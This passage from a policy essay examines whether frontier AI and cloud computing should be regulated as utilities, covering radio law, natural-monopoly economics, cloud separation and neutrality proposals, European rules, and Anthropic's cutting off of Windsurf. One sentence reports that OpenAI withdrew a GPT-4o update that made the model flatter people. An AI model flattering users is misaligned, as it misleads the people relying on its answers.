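The remaining parallel is that both can harm bystanders. A station that drifted onto its neighbour's frequency in 1926 hurt listeners who had no dealings with it, just as a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers hurts patients who have none with the model. Private agreements do not protect such people well. But licensing fixed interference by keeping stations apart, and separating data centres would not stop an attack. Listeners also heard interference immediately and engineers could trace it, while the victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

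A less well-known part of radio law fits this kind of harm better. Anyone may own a Wi-Fi router without a licence, but the manufacturer must first show that the design keeps emissions within FCC limits. The rule is justified by the harm a badly made transmitter does to other people, not by scarcity, and it doesn't require the owner to serve the public interest. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to test every model above some level of capability before release, however plentiful compute became.

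### Radio treaties and the lack of one for compute

Radio waves cross borders, so governments began to coordinate early. Marconi's company, which dominated ship-to-shore radio, had told its operators not to exchange messages with ships that used other makers' equipment. The first international radio treaty, agreed at a conference in Berlin in 1906, set technical rules and also imposed a common carrier's duty by requiring coastal stations to exchange messages with ships whatever system they used.

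The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 194 member states, now runs the system. Its members meet every three or four years to revise a treaty called the Radio Regulations, which divides the spectrum among uses such as broadcasting, aviation and satellites. Each government then licenses its own stations. If a station could cause interference abroad, its government notifies the ITU, which checks the proposed use against the treaty. For many stations, including most satellites, the government must also negotiate with other governments whose systems might be affected. Once the ITU records a station's frequency in its master register, later users must avoid interfering with that station.

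The ITU has no police and cannot fine anyone. The Soviet Union jammed Western broadcasts for much of the Cold War despite the treaty. Most governments still comply most of the time because they benefit directly. If two neighbouring countries put strong stations on the same frequency, both lose their audience near the border.

No such treaty covers compute. Governments don't have to notify an international body before a company within their borders builds a gigawatt cluster or starts a large training run. There is no master register, and the nearest equivalent is one that researchers compiled using satellite photographs. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, but that is one country's policy, designed partly to hold another country back.

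Copying the ITU would not be enough, because the incentives differ. A computing cluster in China does not stop one in Indiana from working, and each government may think it gains by building more. Restraint would have to come from a shared fear of what the models could do, which makes the problem more like arms control than frequency planning. Inspectors could look for large training sites as long as frontier training needs sites that draw as much power as a city. A registry listing each large cluster's owner, main users and planned capacity would be a modest start, but it would become less useful as efficiency gains let developers do the same work on smaller clusters.

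## Is frontier AI a natural monopoly, and must it be one to be a utility?

Congress made broadcasters trustees because frequencies were scarce, but the usual reason for regulating a utility is natural monopoly, in which one company can supply a market more cheaply than two. A second set of power lines down the same street would mostly add cost. If frontier AI is a natural monopoly, competition will eventually fail, and the public will have to choose between a regulated monopolist and an unregulated one. If it isn't, utility rules could create a monopoly by shutting out competitors, much as the ICC's certificates kept new firms out of trucking.

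### When one firm costs less than two

Economists define natural monopoly by cost. If C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q, costs are subadditive when

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for any way of dividing the total between two firms. The simplest case is a fixed cost F plus a constant cost c for each unit, so that C(Q) = F + cQ. Two firms then always spend F more than one, because both pay the fixed cost. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, take this definition from the economist William Baumol. AI seems to fit it, with training as the fixed cost and inference as the cost per unit.

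Suppose, with invented numbers, that training a frontier model costs $5 billion and answering customers' requests costs $1 billion a year. Then suppose a follower finds a way to train a nearly equal model for $0.5 billion.

| First-year cost ($ billion) | Training | Serving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Two firms that each train a frontier model | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| A leader and a cheap follower | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 |

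One firm can still serve the market for less than a leader and a follower together, so by the definition the market remains a natural monopoly. But the follower limits what the leader can charge. If customers would pay a sole supplier $8 billion a year, the leader earns $7 billion a year above its serving costs and recovers its training costs in a little under nine months. If the follower arrives after six months, the leader has earned only $3.5 billion above its serving costs, and the follower can serve the whole market for $1.5 billion in its first year. Unless customers will pay extra for the better model, the leader may never recover the rest of its training costs.

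The threat of entry matters less when a follower would lose more by failing. Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed this idea in the late 1970s in their theory of contestable markets. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* explains that they asked whether a firm's fixed costs are sunk or whether it could sell the assets or use them for something else. An AI developer can rent out its chips, but it can't recover the cost of training a model that nobody wants. The leader has already sunk its $5 billion, so it can cut its price almost to the cost of serving its model and ruin the follower. A follower that expects this may stay out.

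Some followers don't need to profit from the model, though. Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it earns its money from advertising.

### The case for natural monopoly

Before ChatGPT was released, Narechania (2022) made the legal argument, in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, that some machine-learning applications may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and training costs are high and network effects are strong. The average cost of a query keeps falling as a system answers more of them. An application that attracts users early can also learn from their queries, improve, and attract more users. Narechania acknowledged that duplicating software would waste less than duplicating a power plant and a grid, because software's fixed cost is much smaller.

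Two years later, Narechania and Sitaraman extended the argument to the whole AI stack. Their case depends less on strict natural monopoly than on a few firms controlling what everybody else needs. Their market figures, mostly from 2021 to 2023, are out of date, but the mechanisms they describe still operate.

In chips, a dominant supplier can choose whom to serve first. During a shortage, TSMC gave Apple's orders priority over chips for networks and PCs. In cloud computing, customers find it hard to leave. Their engineers learn one company's system, a move can interrupt service, and cloud companies have charged fees for taking data out. Some businesses said a 20 per cent discount would not make them switch. As early as 1961, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone.

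At the model layer, Narechania and Sitaraman point to the cost of training and the growing price of data, since websites such as Reddit had begun to charge for text that early developers took for free. Many firms appear to compete at the application layer, but they depend on the layers below. Narechania and Sitaraman don't think open-weight models solve the problem either, because anyone who runs one at scale still needs chips and usually a cloud company.

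Economists have changed their minds as the market changed. In September 2023 GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. They revised the paper the next year as *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). By then 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, and OpenAI had cut the price of the model's output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months. Scores based on users' comparisons of answers implied that they would prefer the top-ranked model to the second only about 55 per cent of the time. Korinek and Vipra describe the competition as fierce and say that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

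Korinek and Vipra still saw a risk that the market would tip towards one or a few developers, as markets for digital platforms did, and a separate risk from developers' ties to large technology companies. One of several possible causes of tipping is that training costs could outgrow the market. Spending on computing for frontier models had risen about threefold a year, and a market can support only as many developers as its profits can pay for. If training costs triple each year while the profits available to cover them only double, a market that could support 12 developers would support eight after a year and about five after two. Korinek and Vipra leave open whether costs or profits will grow faster.

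Another possible cause of monopoly is a feedback loop in which a developer uses its best model to build the next one. In late 2024, Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and AI's share of such work has grown greatly since. If a lead speeds up a developer's progress, and progress doesn't get harder too quickly, the leader could eventually have no close followers. This is the most serious argument for a future monopoly because the feedback loop doesn't depend on users' data or the cost of a single training run, and followers that spend less have no obvious way to counter it.

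### Fast followers and users' data

Goldstein and Salib agree that training is expensive and inference cheap, but argue that a developer need not reach the frontier to compete. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a considerably better model, which it said had cost just over $5 million. That figure leaves out research and failed experiments, but OpenAI had those costs too, and later developers can reuse what DeepSeek published.

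They give two reasons to expect more followers. The first is that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality about every eight months, according to an Epoch AI estimate they cite. The second is that performance rises slowly with computing power. In the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured in 2020, ten times as much compute lowered a language model's prediction error by only about 11 per cent, so a developer that spends far less is not far behind.

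However, Epoch AI also estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months. If both trends hold, a follower eight months behind pays a quarter of the current frontier price, because the run it wants to match cost half as much as today's and better methods have halved that again. To pay only a tenth, as in the invented example, it would have to be about 13 months behind. If it keeps the same distance from the frontier, its own bill also doubles every eight months. Followers can do better than this by training on a leader's answers, but the trends suggest that following will remain much cheaper than leading while becoming too expensive for most companies.

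Goldstein and Salib also argue that the fixed cost is small compared with the market. They assume a training cost of $1 billion, inference costs of perhaps $5 billion and revenue of more than $10 billion. These figures show that the waste from duplicating training is tolerable, since a second training run would add about 17 per cent to the industry's $6 billion of costs, compared with 83 per cent in the invented example. But costs are still subadditive if each extra query costs the same, because any fixed cost then makes two firms more expensive than one.

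Frontier AI has been compared to a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once the factory is full, a rival may be able to build the next one as cheaply as the original owner. The comparison is weak, because a developer that fills one data centre can copy its model to another for almost nothing, while a rival has to train a model first. So when two developers sell the same thing, frontier AI probably does meet the strict test for a natural monopoly, which is subadditive costs, meaning that one firm could supply the market for less than two. The important questions for policy are how much the duplication costs and what the public gets for it.

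Their argument about users' data is stronger. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics or coding, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers need good problems and reliable ways to check the answers, and they can produce both without many customers. Relying too much on users' approval can even make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter people.

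Korinek and Vipra earlier judged that users' data was a minor source of improvement and that network effects were much weaker than in social media, since nobody gains much when a stranger joins ChatGPT. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a law-journal article, goes further and calls regulators' fears that data will lead to monopoly unjustified. That conclusion is too confident, because some work, such as an electrician's, is hard to simulate, and Goldstein and Salib concede that a model might have to learn it from people on the job. A developer with millions of customers in such trades would then have an advantage.

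The remaining objection is that models differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner or code, others prefer ChatGPT, and many businesses pay for both. Product homogeneity is one of the five criteria in the RAND study *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024), along with economies of scale, economies of scope (savings from using one model for many purposes), sunk costs and network effects. Frontier AI clearly has economies of scale and scope and sunk costs. Its network effects look weak, and its products are similar but not identical.

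### The market in 2026

The lag of open-weight models supports Goldstein and Salib's argument. They put the lag at about six months, close to the six to seven months that Epoch AI found for cyber capabilities in October 2026. In the invented example, a lag of that length would prevent the leader from charging monopoly prices for long, but also from recovering its costs from a single model. The gap in capability can grow even if the lag stays the same, because models improve more in six months when progress is faster. The lag also measures only how far open-weight models are behind models on sale. If a developer keeps its best model for its own research, as the feedback-loop argument suggests it would, outsiders can't see how far behind they are.

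Market shares are harder to establish. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate of business spending on models in 2025 that puts Anthropic at 40 per cent, OpenAI at 27 and Google at 21, but it comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Antitrust agencies measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares, and American agencies call a market highly concentrated when the total exceeds 1,800. The squares of these three shares alone add up to 2,770. But spending figures leave out people who run free models on their own machines, so they overstate how concentrated use is.

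In a natural monopoly, the leader's share should also grow, but OpenAI's share of this market has fallen since the end of 2023, when it was half. Menlo has a reason to flatter Anthropic, but total revenue, which includes sales to consumers as well as businesses, shows the same trend. The Information reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $25 billion and that Anthropic was narrowing the gap. The market therefore looks like an oligopoly whose members can still overtake one another. Entry is also possible for someone with a very large fortune, since Elon Musk's xAI had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding.

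Prices have mostly fallen. OpenAI's o3 cost $10 per million input tokens (pieces of words) when it went on sale in 2025, and the more capable GPT-5 cost $1.25 that August. But buyers care about the cost of a finished task, and newer models often produce far more text while working on one. Epoch AI's figures show that the cost of any fixed level of performance is still falling fast, but it expects the most capable agents to become more expensive. If that happens, customers who need the best model will be exposed to market power, while everyone else will have cheap substitutes.

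Concentration is greater lower in the stack, in chips and cloud computing, as Goldstein and Salib accept. One estimate gave Nvidia 98 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, but that excludes the different kind of chip Google designs for itself. AMD, Intel and Google have been trying to take business from Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Google still hold nearly two-thirds of the cloud market, but the largest developers now have more choice of provider, which gives them bargaining power that a start-up with a small budget lacks. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but OpenAI is now due to use G42's site as well, and Anthropic uses capacity from at least three companies.

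Goldstein and Salib analyse models separately from chips and cloud computing, and they say that this excludes arguments about vertical integration. Those arguments are central to Narechania and Sitaraman's case, because a cloud company can favour its own models and a model developer can favour its own applications. Competition between three or four integrated companies limits this favouritism only if customers can switch between them and the other companies don't do the same thing. The evidence so far favours Goldstein and Salib on the narrow question of whether one developer will serve the whole market for models, but their essay is much less useful on whether a few companies can exploit those that depend on them.

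### Market power and innovation

Even if AI were a natural monopoly, Goldstein and Salib would oppose regulating it as a utility. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, whose 1992 model has firms investing in research to win monopoly profits that last until a rival invents something better. A later study of British industries, which Aghion and Howitt co-wrote, found that patenting was highest where competition was moderate. Goldstein and Salib think AI may be near that middle level, with about four developers at the frontier earning a premium for a few months before followers catch up.

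Under utility regulation, a commission would help decide what quality to require and which investments to allow. The world's leading AI researchers disagree about which methods will work, so a commission could hardly know either. Goldstein and Salib would rather let many companies make large bets and lose money on most of them. A prudence review would be difficult because there is no standard of competence for a training method that no one has tried. Setting the rate base would also be hard, because regulators normally spread a power plant's cost over decades and a frontier model may be out of date within a year.

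Narechania and Sitaraman answer that concentration can itself reduce innovation. A company may never build an application if it expects its supplier to copy it, charge it more or cut it off. The history of the telephone supports them, since equipment makers multiplied once AT&T had to let customers attach other companies' devices. But the FCC achieved that with an access rule, without having to choose which devices were worth making. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Goldstein and Salib say that measures designed to increase competition are consistent with their analysis. Their objection is much stronger against a regulator that approves prices and investments than against one that only stops a supplier from discriminating.

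### Utilities without a monopoly

American law allows a state to regulate a business's prices even if the business is not a monopoly. In 1933 New York's Milk Control Board set a minimum price of nine cents for a quart of milk in shops, because prices had fallen so low that farmers were losing money. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a loaf of bread for 18 cents, the minimum price for the milk alone, and a court fined him $5. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). Justice Owen Roberts agreed that the dairy industry was not a public utility in the usual sense and that nobody had suggested it was a monopoly. But the Court held that a state may regulate any business, including its prices, if the rule is reasonable and serves the public welfare.

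*Nebbia* settles what a legislature may do under constitutional due process, and leaves it to decide when regulation is wise. The 2022 casebook *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, by Morgan Ricks, Ganesh Sitaraman, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand, offers one guide. It treats essential, general-purpose services, such as railways and computer operating systems, as a single field of law, whether or not one firm could supply each of them most cheaply. The legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman similarly looks for scale, necessity and the vulnerability of the people who depend on the service.

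This approach has a precedent in *Munn*, where nine firms controlled the Chicago grain elevators. It also covers harms that a test for monopoly would miss. Goldstein and Salib imagine that in 2045 four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, having automated about 6 per cent of the economy, while competition holds their profits to 1 per cent of sales. A regulator who looked only for monopoly prices would find nothing wrong. Yet those four companies would decide who could use the technology and for what, and a business that lost its access might not survive a move to another supplier.

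The definition excludes too little. Cloud computing is essential and general-purpose, and AI models are becoming so, but the same could be said of steel, lorries, cement and spreadsheets, and few people want a commission to oversee all of those. In *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, McNish (2026) similarly asks why the law should make Google share a valuable web index it has built but not make Tesla share a valuable chassis it has built for electric cars.

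McNish answers by revising the definition of natural monopoly. McNish argues that economists have not identified a new technology as a natural monopoly since the 1930s because they kept defining the term as an exception to perfect competition after they had stopped believing that most markets were perfectly competitive. The revised test applies to an asset or service instead of a whole company, and it has five requirements. The service must have economies of scale or network effects that continue however large it grows. Different suppliers' versions of it must be similar. A regulator must be able to separate it from the company's competitive businesses. It must have looked like a natural monopoly for long enough to rule out a temporary lead, and regulating it must serve an important social purpose.

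Frontier models fail this test for now. They differ in ways that customers pay for, and GPT-4's clear lead lasted little more than a year. Raw cloud computing comes closer to passing, because providers sell much the same product and the same three firms have led the market for years. But three firms of that size can all survive, which suggests that the savings from scale run out before one firm serves the whole market. ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines come closest, since no other company makes them. ASML is Dutch, however, and sells to a handful of chipmakers, so an American utility commission would have little to regulate.

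Natural monopoly is a good test for the heaviest forms of regulation. An exclusive territory makes sense only if a second supplier would be wasteful, and a regulator has little reason to fix prices that competition is already pushing down. But the test is too strict for a nondiscrimination rule. A steamboat owner in 1835 had to take passengers even if another boat was leaving in an hour, and a start-up that has built its product on one company's cloud has more trouble switching suppliers than those passengers did.

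## What would utility and common-carrier rules require of cloud providers and model developers?

The two most detailed American proposals on access to AI come with draft statutes, one for cloud computing and one for models. Both are from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University, and build on a plan that Narechania and Sitaraman published in 2024. Neither proposal depends on showing that AI is a natural monopoly.

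Narechania and Sitaraman's plan would bar cloud companies from owning AI models or applications, so that they would have no products of their own to favour. They could keep designing chips if regulators thought that doing both improved service. A separated cloud company could still refuse a customer or charge it more than the customer's competitors, so the plan would also require cloud companies to serve all comers, with limited exceptions, at uniform published prices. Regulators might also set those prices. Cloud companies would have to make their systems work with each other's, so that a developer could train a model with one company and run it with another.

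Narechania and Sitaraman think separation rules are easier to enforce than neutrality rules, because a regulator only has to check whether a company owns a forbidden business. Customers may also be afraid to report neutrality violations by a supplier they depend on.

Some interoperability proposals go further and might require competing developers to train a shared model through federated learning, in which each developer keeps its data on its own machines. This would reduce the advantage of the developer with the most users but also leave customers with fewer models to choose from. A more modest proposal is a common API, which would let software written for an OpenAI model send the same request to a Google one.

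### A draft law for the cloud

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) proposes the cloud bill, partly in response to favouritism that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already found. A large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for scarce chips so that it could serve its partner, a big model developer. Ownership also affected which models customers could easily get. In August 2025, Microsoft's Azure included GPT-5 in its built-in menu of models, while Amazon's and Google's cloud services did not. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, which developed GPT-5.

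Under the bill, cloud companies would have 12 months to give up any business that develops, sells or uses AI models, AI applications or online software. They could still use AI to run their own operations. The separated companies could not share directors or staff. By comparison, AT&T had about two years to hand over its local telephone companies, and local calls were easier to distinguish from other services than most cloud products are.

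Ramzanali would separate raw computing, storage and the tools for building software on them from models and finished software. The tools stay with computing and storage because cloud companies blend them with that infrastructure too thoroughly to separate. This division could be awkward for Amazon's Bedrock service, which lets cloud customers choose among models from Anthropic, Meta and others. Read literally, the bill would forbid a separated Amazon Web Services (AWS) to offer Bedrock, even if AWS had no stake in any of the developers, because the service makes AI models available to customers. Yet a neutrality rule should encourage services that treat every developer equally.

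The bill exempts companies that compute only for themselves. Ramzanali gives Meta's data centres as an example and accepts that a developer could stay integrated by building its own. Long leases of whole data centres might also fall outside the bill, which borrows a standard definition of cloud computing as on-demand access to a "shared pool" of resources. The bill would therefore cover the largest training clusters less well than the ordinary cloud services that start-ups buy.

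The neutrality part of the bill requires the same access, price and quality for customers in similar positions, including the cloud company's own affiliates. It also bans several common practices outright:

- discounts for volume or for promising to spend a certain amount
- free credits and trials for new customers
- fees for moving data out, known as egress fees
- bundles that combine cloud services with unrelated products
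- the use of customers' private information to compete with them.

Companies would have to publish all their prices, along with their policies on refusing service and on whom they serve first.

The ban on volume discounts is stricter than telephone law, which allows reasonable differences between classes of customer. Ramzanali objects that cloud discounts are secret and make customers reluctant to leave. But a developer that commits to years of purchases makes a new data centre less risky, and so cheaper, to finance, and the bill would stop the cloud company from passing on that saving. A rule that allowed published discounts, open to anyone who made the same commitment, would end the secrecy while still letting the company pass on the saving.

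The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general could enforce the law, and injured customers could sue for three times their losses, which might persuade some frightened customers to complain. In a talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali is less insistent on separation, treating it as a step to take if necessary, alongside interoperability and nondiscrimination.

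### Cloud rules in Europe and Britain

The European Union's Data Act, whose main rules have applied since September 2025, already gives cloud customers a right to leave their provider. A customer gives up to two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. Providers may charge what the move costs them until January 2027, when switching fees become illegal. Free exit helps most with standard services, because a customer that has built its software around one company's special features still has to rewrite it.

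The EU is also close to applying its Digital Markets Act to the cloud. The Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need in order to reach customers. The European Commission opened investigations of AWS and Azure in November 2025, and in June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both are gatekeepers. Neither meets the Act's usual size thresholds, so the Commission relied on their scale and on how hard it is for customers to switch. It also called AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor" in customers' choice of cloud, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*.

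On 30 November 2026, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that the European Commission was set to confirm within weeks its view that the two units are gatekeepers. The companies would then have six months to comply. They would face limits on favouring their own services and would have to let customers move data and combine providers. CNA's sources also mentioned new conditions but gave no details. Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers* reports that fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Amazon says the burden could make Europe less competitive, and Microsoft complains that the Commission has overlooked Google's growth.

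Britain investigated earlier but has done less. In July 2025 an inquiry group at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that AWS and Microsoft each had up to 40 per cent of the British cloud market and that customers hardly ever switched. It also found that Microsoft charged more for its business software on competitors' clouds than on its own. The group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose rules on them.

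Kirkwood's *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the CMA's board chose not to pursue this for cloud services and accepted voluntary commitments on egress fees and interoperability. The CMA said it would review progress after six months, and it opened a separate investigation into Microsoft's business software. Its *Proposed decision* (2026), published that October, would give Microsoft strategic market status in business software.

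The companies' promises to Britain included extending the EU's Data Act standards to British customers, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions Around Use* (2026). That EU law may therefore be the main reason British customers can leave a provider more easily.

None of these European or British measures separates cloud companies from their AI businesses or sets the price of computing. Narechania and Sitaraman reject the objection that AI changes too quickly to regulate, arguing that products change fast but the industry's structure does not, and that waiting lets companies entrench themselves. The cloud market supports their argument, since the three companies that led it when the British inquiries began in 2023 still lead it. But the British authorities took three years to obtain voluntary promises, and a regulator that slow would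 have more trouble with models, where the leader has changed in less than three years.

### The price of a chip-hour

Neither of the Vanderbilt drafts sets prices. Narechania and Sitaraman include rate-setting among their tools, and Matt Huber and Holly Buck, in a 2025 essay quoted by Ramzanali and Rajan, suggest making large AI systems provide "reasonable rates and access". Cloud profits give some reason to consider regulating rates. AWS had an operating profit of $45.6 billion on sales of $128.7 billion in 2025, or about 35%, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. That margin can still be a modest return on very expensive equipment, so regulators compare profit with capital instead of sales.

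This example, with invented figures, applies the formula that state commissions use for electric companies to compute. A company spends $10 billion on a cluster of 250,000 chips, including the buildings, and writes the cost off over five years at $2 billion a year. The commission allows a 10 per cent return on the cost not yet written off, which is $1 billion in the first year. Power, staff and maintenance cost another $0.5 billion, so the company may collect $3.5 billion that year. If the chips are in use 80 per cent of the time, the company sells about 1.75 billion chip-hours a year (a chip-hour is one chip for one hour), and the price is $2 per chip-hour.

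| Year | Capital left at start ($bn) | Depreciation ($bn) | 10% return ($bn) | Running cost ($bn) | Allowed revenue ($bn) | Price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | $2.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.3 | $1.88 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 | $1.66 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 | $1.54 |

Suppose that at the start of the third year new chips do the same work at half the cost, and the market price of an hour on the old chips falls from $2 to $1. The regulated price is $1.77, and the company still has $6 billion to recover. If it charges the market price, it will collect about $3.4 billion less over the remaining three years than the formula allows.

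The commission could keep the regulated price and let customers bear the loss. Electricity customers usually have to accept this because they can't move to another company's wires, but cloud customers can switch providers, and the Data Act is making that cheaper. If half of them left, the price for the rest would have to double to about $3.54, and more would leave. To prevent that, the commission would have to give the company an exclusive territory, which makes little sense for a service that customers can buy from another state over the internet.

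If the commission cut the price to $1, shareholders would bear the loss. To an investor who wants a 10 per cent return, the cluster would be worth about $3.1 billion instead of $6 billion. Basing the price on the cost of an efficient new cluster, as the FCC did for local telephone networks, would cause similar losses whenever chips improved. Investors would expect these losses and want a higher return before paying for another cluster.

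The commission might instead let the company write the cluster off over three years. The price would then start at $2.76. By the end of the second year, the company would have $3.3 billion left to recover, close to the cluster's value after the fall in prices. The first customers would therefore have paid for most of the loss in advance.

Taxpayers could also bear the loss. A March 2026 paper, *After the AI Crash*, proposes turning stranded data centres into a public cloud, according to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *governing artificial intelligence*. Shareholders would still take the loss if the government bought this cluster for $3.1 billion, but taxpayers would take it if the government paid $6 billion.

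In a shortage the regulated price would be too low. If the market price rose to $3 while the regulated price stayed at $2, the customers who got the chips would together gain about $1.75 billion a year, and some would be tempted to resell their time. The commission would then have to decide which customers got chips at the lower price. A commission can take its time setting a price for a power station, which lasts for decades, but compute can become much cheaper or much scarcer between rate cases. Rules on equal treatment suit compute better because a commission can apply them without knowing the right price.

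### A neutrality rule for models

Ramzanali and Rajan's *AI Neutrality* proposes a rule for developers that sell access to their models through an API. Its sample statute borrows its main wording from the Communications Act of 1934. A developer could not discriminate unjustly or unreasonably among similar customers in price, speed, reliability, limits on use or access to new versions. The developer's own applications, its investors, its partners and the companies it invests in would all count as customers. For example, OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in the legal assistant Harvey, so OpenAI could not unreasonably favor Harvey over similar legal start-ups.

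Developers could still charge more for faster service, as long as the tiers were not unreasonably discriminatory. They could not make customers buy an unrelated product to get a model, charge them for switching to another model, or use private information from a customer's application to compete with it. Like cloud companies under Ramzanali's bill, they would have to publish their prices and policies on refusing service.

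The draft has three exceptions. A developer would not have to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or anyone on the federal government's sanctions and security lists. It would not have to obstruct compliance with a law or court order. The third exception covers fraud, illegal activity and security incidents, but it is badly worded. It provides that the statute does not require a developer to "protect against" such activity, among other things. Read literally, this excuses developers from preventing fraud, when the purpose is to let them refuse service in order to prevent it. The wording is easy to fix, but Congress would still have to decide how much suspicion justifies a refusal.

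Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to pass the rule. The FTC might be able to adopt it under its existing powers over unfair competition, but they expect companies would sue. They doubt that developers would accept meaningful limits voluntarily.

### Why Anthropic cut off Windsurf

Ramzanali and Rajan's main case study is Windsurf, the coding start-up that lost direct access to Claude at five days' notice. By April 2025 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. News of a deal came out in early May. Anthropic gave notice less than a month later, and some of Windsurf's users left for competing tools.

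Anthropic gave two reasons. A spokesperson said it was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships", meaning that it had limited computing power and preferred to use it for customers who would stay. Co-founder Kaplan made the same point and added that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Ramzanali and Rajan see a further motive in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, which neither the spokesperson nor Kaplan mentioned.

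OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf collapsed, partly because Windsurf worried about what OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would mean for its product. In July Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and other leaders. Another start-up, Cognition, bought the rest of the company. By January 2026 Windsurf's default model was based on Claude again.

Ramzanali and Rajan say the neutrality rule would have protected Windsurf. They are clearly right if Anthropic cut Windsurf's supply because of who was about to own the company, since the rule exists to stop that. If Anthropic did so because capacity was short, the rule would have required it to ration capacity among Windsurf, Windsurf's competitors and Claude Code by the same standard. Windsurf might still have lost some supply, but Claude Code would have had to share the shortage.

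The rule would also go further than the Windsurf case. It makes no exception for American competitors, so Anthropic would have to sell Claude to OpenAI itself. Anthropic could reasonably worry that OpenAI would use Claude's answers to train its own models. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid this, and a ban that applied to every customer would probably count as reasonable. But it would be hard to enforce, because requests made for training can look much like ordinary ones. Developers can also refuse to serve a customer's customer. In January 2026 the press reported that Anthropic had restricted xAI's use of Claude through Cursor, a coding tool from another company that was Anthropic's customer.

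Ramzanali and Rajan argue that competition between developers may result in a "serial monopoly", in which one developer after another has the best model for a few months and uses that time to hurt the customers it competes with. This is their answer to people who think competition makes a rule unnecessary because a start-up that loses one model can switch to another. Windsurf's experience gives them some support. It lost some users when it lost direct access to Claude, even though it could offer them models from other developers.

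### Measuring equal quality

Speed, reliability, usage limits and the release date of each version are easy to record, even if models change often. Answer quality is harder to compare because a model can answer the same question differently each time. To test it, a regulator could send the same tasks through the developer's own application and through a competitor's connection. If each route solves 90 per cent of tasks on average, a test of 1,000 tasks on each would show a gap of more than 2.6 percentage points about one time in 20 by chance alone. Reducing that margin to one point would take about 7,000 tasks on each route. The regulator would have to repeat the test for every new version, but software can run most of it, so monthly releases are not a serious obstacle.

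Favouritism before a model's release is harder to prevent. A developer can train its model to work well with its own coding tool and give its engineers several weeks' head start. A competitor might then get the same model on the same day, at the same speed and price, and still have a worse product. A rule like the FCC's for AT&T's separate subsidiary could require a developer's own applications to use the public API and wait for the public release. This would remove the head start, but the developer would still decide which tools the model learned to use.

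Narechania and Sitaraman would address such problems through separation, with neutrality as the second-best choice. Ramzanali and Rajan don't propose separating models from applications, so their rule would have to deal with the kind of favouritism that is hardest to prove.

### Rationing scarce capacity

A rule that protects "similarly situated" customers is hardest to apply when there is not enough capacity for all of them. Suppose a developer can supply 100 units of computing. The team behind its own coding tool wants 60, a large competitor wants 60 and a start-up wants 30. If the developer cut everyone by a third, they would get 40, 40 and 20, but next time each would have a reason to exaggerate its needs. Serving whoever signed up first would probably favour the developer's own tool. An auction would too, because the developer would be paying itself whatever the tool's team bid.

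Railways had this problem when coal cars were short. They shared the cars out among the mines, but some railways did not count the cars that a mine filled with fuel for the railway's own engines toward that mine's share. A mine that sold coal to the railway therefore got extra cars. The Interstate Commerce Commission ordered railways to count them, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1910. The commission could make this rule without deciding which mine's coal the country needed most.

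Ramzanali and Rajan's draft similarly bans developers from favouring affiliates when supply is limited and otherwise lets them choose how to ration, as long as the method is reasonable and published. Narechania and Sitaraman would also make chip companies serve their customers equally, at least until chips are easier to get.

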